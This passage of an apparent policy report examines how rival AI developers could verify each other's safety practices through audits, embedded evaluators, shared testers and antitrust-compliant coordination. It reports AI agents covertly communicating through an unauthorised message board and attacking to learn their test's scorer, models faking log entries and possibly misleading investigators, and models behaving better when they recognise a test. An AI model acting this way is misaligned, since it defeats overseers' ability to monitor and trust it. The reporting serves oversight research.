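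Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to account for companies choosing whether to join, a weakness in such comparisons. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, an AI standards body without penalties might do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to make companies accept costs for the public's benefit.

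Membership can even be a sign that a company is careless. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that a programme without explicit sanctions may attract poor performers, who have the most to gain from its good reputation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is careful. If 60 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would join such a programme, learning that the rival has joined lowers the developer's estimate to 53 per cent.

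These studies of Responsible Care use data from before the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. A related environmental standard, ISO 14001, offers some evidence of what certification can add. It covers only management procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but outside auditors check them. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than they would have done without certification. This is encouraging for management standards with outside checks. But a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than an AI company's caution, and the auditors in that study did not have to judge a technology that changed every few months. (The next section covers how outsiders can inspect AI companies.)

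### Rules written by the leading companies

Smaller companies worry instead that the leading developers will write a standard to suit themselves. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. Gomez has a commercial interest in who writes the rules, but he does not simply oppose safety rules, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Cohere among the developers with a published policy.

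Schelling's theory partly supports this complaint. When several standards would all be better than none, a developer may accept one that favours its rivals because the alternative is no coordination. Whoever writes the first credible standard therefore has an advantage. The three companies could, for example, require every developer to use expensive tests that the three have already built. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

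Hassabis's proposal partly answers this by exempting start-ups and academics and giving open-source developers a place on the board. But the rules are also meant to cover every frontier-class model, wherever it comes from, and a start-up might build one. If the body exempted that start-up, the larger companies would face an untested rival. If it did not, the exemption would help only companies that were not at the frontier anyway. It would make more sense to base the exemption on a model's measured abilities than on a company's size, and to have the body pay for the tests. Independent board members could also publish their reasons for each requirement, so outsiders could see whether it addressed a real danger.

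Even the companies that would benefit disagree about who should be in charge. According to Axios, Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that can block a release from the start, while Sam Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Meta signed the White House Accord but is not among the companies planning the Authority.

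A developer outside the body matters most if it is close to the frontier. Even if the members trust one another, doubt about one company that could overtake them may be enough to make them all rush, as in the example of Zuckerberg's reply to the call for a slowdown. If the outsider were two years behind, the members could probably ignore it for a while.

The body could learn something about outside developers without their cooperation. In 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made available for anyone to download. But testing a released model only shows what it can do, not how carefully its developer tested it or what the developer is training next. The testing also comes too late to recall the model, because people have already downloaded it.

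Governments can bring in companies that would rather stay out. In November 2026 advisers to California's governor recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent tests throughout training and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). They are not yet law, and California would struggle to enforce them against a developer with no business there. Hassabis's market-access rule has a similar limit. It would give a foreign company a strong reason to submit any model it wanted to sell in the United States, but no reason to submit one it used only at home.

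## Audits, embedded evaluators and shared testers

If two developers adopt the same standard, each knows what the other should do but still has to judge whether the other complies. An auditor can look inside a company in ways its rivals cannot, and the auditor's report gives them evidence about the company's conduct. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely the auditor is to catch a violation when there is one.

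Suppose developer 1 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that developer 2 is honest, meaning that it tests fully. This is below the belief cutoff of 2/3, so developer 1 would rush. An auditor then examines developer 2. This auditor gives a clean report to 95 per cent of honest companies and catches 70 per cent of cheats. Out of 100 companies like developer 2, 60 would be honest and 57 of those would pass, along with 12 of the 40 cheats. A clean report therefore raises the chance that developer 2 is honest to 57 out of 69, or 83 per cent, and developer 1 tests. If the auditor caught only 20 per cent of cheats, 32 of them would pass. The chance would then be 57 out of 89, or 64 per cent, and developer 1 would still rush.

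| Share of cheats the auditor catches | Confidence after a clean report | Confidence after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 27% |
| 29% | 67% | 21% |
| 70% | 83% | 10% |
| 80% | 88% | 9% |

In this example, a clean report changes what developer 1 does only if the auditor catches at least about 29 per cent of cheats. The auditor has to be better when there are more rivals. A developer with three rivals needs to be about 87 per cent sure of each, which requires an auditor who catches roughly 80 per cent of cheats. Weak audits can also work in combination. Clean reports from two auditors who each catch 20 per cent of cheats would raise developer 1's confidence to 68 per cent, provided they don't miss the same things.

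Without the audit, developer 1 would always rush, but with the better auditor it tests in 69 cases out of 100. This happens even though an audit does not make rivals more trusting on average, since the bad reports cancel out the good ones.

### Who sees the report

If the report goes only to developer 2's board, developer 1 is still 60 per cent confident and still rushes. A private audit could help if developer 1 knew about it and expected the board to act on bad news. For that to work in the example, about a quarter of the developers caught cheating would need to have boards that corrected it. A board that had approved the cheating would be unlikely to correct it.

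Letting the company decide whether to publish works better if everyone knows that the audit took place. Only a company with a bad report would then keep quiet, so silence would lower developer 1's confidence to 10 per cent. But if only half of all companies commission audits, and they do so in secret, a silent company may have failed its audit or never had one. Developer 1 cannot tell which, so its confidence falls only to 48 per cent. The signatories of the White House Accord could therefore help by naming the auditors they have agreed to hire.

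Developer 2 also has to know that developer 1 has read the report, because developer 1 tests only after seeing a clean result. An audit report therefore works best as a public signal.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR has published more reviews of AI companies than most evaluation organisations. Its *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models. Some of its assessments cover models that are about to be released. After METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been redacted, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions, and that METR did not intend the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

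Other reviews check a company's own account of its risks. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the full text and assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding parts from the public. Rivals still cannot read those parts, but they have an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them.

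METR's verdicts are sometimes unfavourable. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems that automate research, and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. Unfavourable findings like these make METR's favourable ones more valuable, because rivals have no other easy way to judge how often it catches problems.

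The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much can remain hidden from outsiders even when a company cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked.

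The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned and collaborated. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the breach had spread or whether the planned fixes would work. Rivals could therefore learn a lot about how the agents behaved, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace such behaviour back to training and judge the remedies, could take weeks or months.

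OpenAI also controlled the evidence. It had locked away the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 records, covering slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

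Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the records also contained small entries that the company's models had faked, apparently without its knowledge, whereas auditors usually worry about falsification by the company itself.

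OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its findings, but rivals might reasonably suspect that such a report is too lenient.

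### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, who would have continuing, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's evaluators would have permanent access. Sam Altman matched the pledge and also promised "employee-like access" in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026).

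Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six team members have company hardware and office space. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

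On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and other reports show that this access has limits, which are clearest in the agreement with Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
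|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, permanently under Amodei's pledge | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Systems | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
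| Redactions | Set categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its staff's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who dealt with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports all three views.

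The terms support much of Korbak's complaint, though he may be bitter about his dismissal. So far OpenAI has provided less than Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most valuable one for a rival deciding whether to test.

Rivals will not see everything the four organisations find. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would at least know where evidence is missing.

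METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. The review took 11 weeks and appeared on 5 November, so it must have begun before Anthropic announced its narrower redaction rules.

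The published part still revealed much about Anthropic's speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI, and that the company had finished training three unreleased models since July. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a developer that learns a close rival is strong can respond by cutting its precautions. An evaluator that wants to encourage restraint might do better to publish more about whether a company keeps its safety rules and less about how fast it is progressing.

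### One tester for several companies

Reports written under different terms are hard to compare. In a 2026 pilot, METR assessed several companies over the same period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. A shared assessor removes some of the doubt about what each company means by an adequate check, but the pilot covered only four weeks and did not include xAI.

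Government institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models from several companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit them, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Stopping after the first analysis would have produced a misleadingly reassuring report, so the time a tester has can matter as much as its access.

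The UK institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. All models face the same network, so their results can be compared. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model was better. The networks also had no active defenders, so the institute could not conclude that either model would succeed against a well-protected company.

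These results gave both companies and their rivals the same measurement of a dangerous ability, from a tester that neither company had hired. If both companies had made completing this range a threshold, each would have known that the other had crossed it. But a range measures only what a model can do, and a company whose model scores highly might have excellent safeguards or poor ones.

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results together that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models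 to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Claude or better.

A competitor has a good reason to look hard for faults, so its praise is more credible than a hired reviewer's. But it may also exaggerate the faults it finds, or agree with its rival that each will review the other leniently. Each company published some results favourable to the other, which makes exaggeration less likely. The exchange also let each company see which tests the other thought worth running. It did not cover unreleased models or either company's internal conduct, and it took place too late to affect the release of the models tested.

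### How much an audit can rule out

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to define how much confidence different audits justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
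| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some of the system's inner workings, logs, records of decisions and interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
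| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of cheating |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the highest level anyone had achieved. It recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and said AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. It calls its cost estimates very uncertain, but $5 million a year would be only 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest companies that must publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though the paper also openly discusses what audits miss.

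How useful an audit is depends on what kind of cheating a rival suspects. An AAL-2 audit might catch 80 per cent of companies that are careless but only 10 per cent of those that deliberately hide what they do. If the cheats were split evenly between the two kinds, the auditor would catch 45 per cent of them, and a clean report would raise developer 1's confidence from 60 to 72 per cent. If all the cheats were deliberate, that confidence would rise to only 61 per cent. A rival that fears deception will therefore want an audit at AAL-3 or above, which may not be available yet.

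Audits also go out of date. Brundage and his co-authors warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Suppose an honest company has a 5 per cent chance each month of starting to cut corners. Developer 1's confidence of 83 per cent after a clean report would drop to 67 per cent after four months and 64 per cent after five, at which point it would go back to rushing. Brundage and his colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Embedded evaluators would make this easier because they would be there to notice the changes.

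A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In one automated assessment that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked in about 13 per cent of conversations that it might be in a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, but an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. An honest developer could then pass an audit and still have a dangerous model. For this reason, Apollo plans to examine how OpenAI's models behave in ordinary internal use as well as in tests.

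### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can replace one that reports bad news. If each auditor caught 70 per cent of cheats, a cheating company that could hire up to four in turn and publish only the first clean report would have a 76 per cent chance of getting one. A rival that suspected this would be only 66 per cent confident after a clean report, just below the cutoff.

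*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a way to make auditors more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay for pollution audits. Some factories received randomly assigned auditors, who got a fixed fee from a central fund and had their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI company's safeguards, so AI auditors would probably have more room to be lenient.

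METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still needs companies to give it access. Goodfire may have a different conflict. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and his co-authors propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

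States have begun to write rules for AI audits. Illinois requires outside audits under SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the bills that Anthropic supported. Such a requirement stops a company from quietly skipping the audit, so rivals know that a result exists even if they have not seen it, but it does not by itself stop the company from choosing a lenient auditor. A California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to join a public register before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give people a way to report misconduct. A register would let rivals see who had audited a company and whether anyone had complained, but enrolling would not prove that an auditor was any good.

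### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another for more than four decades. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, observe its work and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings but discloses them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting.

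The executives hear the ratings together, so the ratings are close to common knowledge among the people who need them. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A rival can therefore expect a badly rated company to have a reason to improve.

Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from nuclear companies' belief that an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. In his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of confidential criticism from INPO achieved little compared with a shutdown and pressure from the rest of the industry. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left.

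Rees judged INPO a success, and the industry's record improved. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, as there were for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. INPO and the regulator also both missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

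The companies that founded INPO mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by helping one another. Later evidence suggests that such an arrangement can also work under competition. Many reactors began selling their power in competitive markets from the late 1990s, and Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no sign that they became less safe. Some measures of safety improved. However, an AI developer might gain a lasting technological lead by cutting its tests short, while a power company gains nothing comparable by neglecting maintenance.

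The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 and recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but as a supplement to government regulation. INPO can report a stubborn company to a regulator with the power to close its plants. An AI institute without such a regulator would have to rely on embarrassment, insurance and the threat of expulsion.

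AI companies could copy the yearly meeting without publishing anything that would help other developers build stronger models. An inspector could rate how well each company followed its own safety rules and read out the ratings to all the chief executives at once. (The next section covers whether competition law would allow them to act on what they heard.)

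## What competition law and trade secrets allow developers to share

A competition authority would normally worry about a meeting where rival chief executives hear how each company has behaved. Being able to observe one another makes it easier for rivals to keep a promise to charge high prices as well as a promise to test fully.

The prisoner's dilemma version of the testing game describes a cartel if "tests fully" is replaced with "charges the high price" and "rushes" with "undercuts". As with repeated testing, two sellers that see each other's prices after every round can sustain the high price if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. If undercutting stays hidden for three rounds, that chance must be at least 69 per cent. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that detecting secret price cuts is a cartel's central problem.

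### The Danish concrete case

Denmark's competition authority once ended this kind of secrecy among makers of ready-mixed concrete, who published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, typically of 25 to 30 per cent. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions and publish what each plant actually charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped prices would fall as builders used the figures to find cheaper suppliers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for these grades instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year of the first publication, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent.

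Four plants around Aarhus, which together held nearly all of the local market, raised their prices by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July 1994, just after the first figures appeared. Before then, their prices had differed from the average by up to 30 per cent, but afterwards they stayed within 2 to 4 per cent of it.

Demand was recovering from a recession, but the plants had spare capacity and the price of cement fell. In a working-paper version, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) added that the prices of grades the authority did not cover in its publications rose only in line with prices in general. This is probably the best evidence that publication caused the increase, since the researchers had no figures from before 1994 or from other regions. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

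A list price resembles a frontier safety policy, because both show what a company says it will do. The invoices showed what each plant had actually done, as an audit might for an AI developer. The authority's figures were credible because it had access to those invoices. Albaek and colleagues doubt that a trade association could have produced equally credible figures, because companies with a reason to give secret discounts also have a reason to misreport them. An audit that gave AI developers such credible figures on one another's prices or output could help them collude, but a report on how a model resists misuse would be much less useful for that purpose.

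### What counts as an agreement in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff first has to show that the companies agreed on something, but the companies need not have signed anything or even met. In the Interstate Circuit case of 1939, a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired, without direct proof that they had talked to one another. Like the joint email to Fred and Barney in the earlier example, the letter let each distributor know that the others had received the same request.

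Acting alike does not by itself prove an illegal agreement. In 2007 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's regions, because the plaintiffs had alleged only parallel conduct that each company might have chosen independently. A developer that reads about a rival's pause and independently decides to slow down therefore faces fairly low antitrust risk.

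A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do the same takes a greater risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive explained on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and did not have to show that the rival had accepted.

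A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 tests whether AI executives' public statements can amount to an illegal agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four paying subscribers are suing the companies on behalf of other subscribers like them. They say the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. The companies could reply that they never agreed on a particular slowdown.

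*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused to let SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, separate itself from the case. The ruling does not decide whether there was an agreement.

The same companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. Joint lobbying generally does not break the Sherman Act, even if the proposed law would restrict competition, under a doctrine that dates from a 1961 Supreme Court case. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

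### How courts judge agreements and shared information

If developers made an agreement, its legality depends heavily on how a court classifies it. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing agreements that courts condemn "naked" agreements to fix prices or restrict output without examining their effects. Courts judge restraints that are part of a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow the development of new capabilities could look like a restriction of output, but a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable would not.

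A concern for safety might not make the first kind of agreement lawful. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. However, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. His argument is easier to make for a joint test than for a general slowdown.

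Sharing information can also break the law, even if the companies make no promise about how they will act on it. Courts generally apply the rule of reason here too. They are more suspicious if the market has few sellers and the information is private, recent and specific to each company. A discussion of unreleased models among the leading AI developers could meet all of these conditions. Passing data through an intermediary is not a complete defence. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court revived claims about pricing software shared by competitors, with an emphasis on the software's use of non-public data.

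The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, including joint testing, by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their agreement also owe private plaintiffs only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times as much. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a court found that they had lost 5 per cent of the value, the damages would be $120 million if the companies had given notice and $360 million if they had not.

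The Act would help developers that built a test together. But it generally does not cover promises to restrict their research outside the joint project, so it would not protect an agreement to slow each company's own training. Since 2004 it has also covered standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that participate in those bodies. The planned Standards Authority might therefore gain protection that its founders would lack.

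### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. A single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice. The article mentions limits on "technical development", which comes close to describing pacing. Companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

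In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The carmakers had also worked together on the cleaning technology, and the Commission did not object to some of that cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. The case suggests that AI developers would probably face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum set of tests than if they agreed never to exceed it.

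In 1999, however, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to jointly stop producing their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society as a whole. Because the agreement restricted what companies sold, it is a more encouraging precedent for AI developers than the American engineers' case. But the manufacturers gave up old, inferior products, whereas pacing would delay better ones.

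### Five kinds of coordination, from lower to higher risk

Courts have not ruled on most of these arrangements between AI developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as relatively safe, and discussing release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier.

| What developers do | Likely legal risk | What could change it |
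|---|---|---|
| Share a test method | Low | Higher if the method unfairly keeps smaller rivals out |
| Announce a capability threshold | Low if each acts alone | Higher if the announcement invites rivals to match it |
| Share test results | Low to moderate | Higher if the results reveal unreleased products or plans |
| Agree on a release date | High | Lower if it is a small, necessary part of a joint safety project |
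| Agree to slow training | Highest | Lower if a government orders it or a law exempts it |

A developer can do much of what the testing game requires using only the first three, but those three leave doubt about whether a rival will stop. Companies take the most legal risk when they try to remove that doubt by promising to stop. Coordinated pausing and a contract that takes effect when enough companies sign would both include such a promise.

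### The dispute over an exemption

The developers have asked for different amounts of legal protection. In September, Amodei wrote that the US government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger request than permission to discuss threats.

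The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, but stressed that this was his personal opinion (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion. On 17 September he said his department was considering an update to its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. He promised a meeting to any leading AI company that wanted one, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The existing guidance, from 2014, reassures companies that share technical information about attacks,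 but does not settle whether companies can coordinate AI development.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidance on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, but AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they had still not issued one after the comment period closed in May. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on corporate use of AI, which Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes as a reminder of companies' duties under existing law. The memo addresses a different question from what competitors may share.

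Several proposals would create a safe harbour, a defined kind of conduct that the law protects. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal American technology. It is narrow, so it would not obviously permit a slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

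The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, suggested a safe harbour for joint research by companies that together hold up to 25 per cent of the market. This would do little for the leading developers, whose combined share is probably much higher.

### How real the legal danger is

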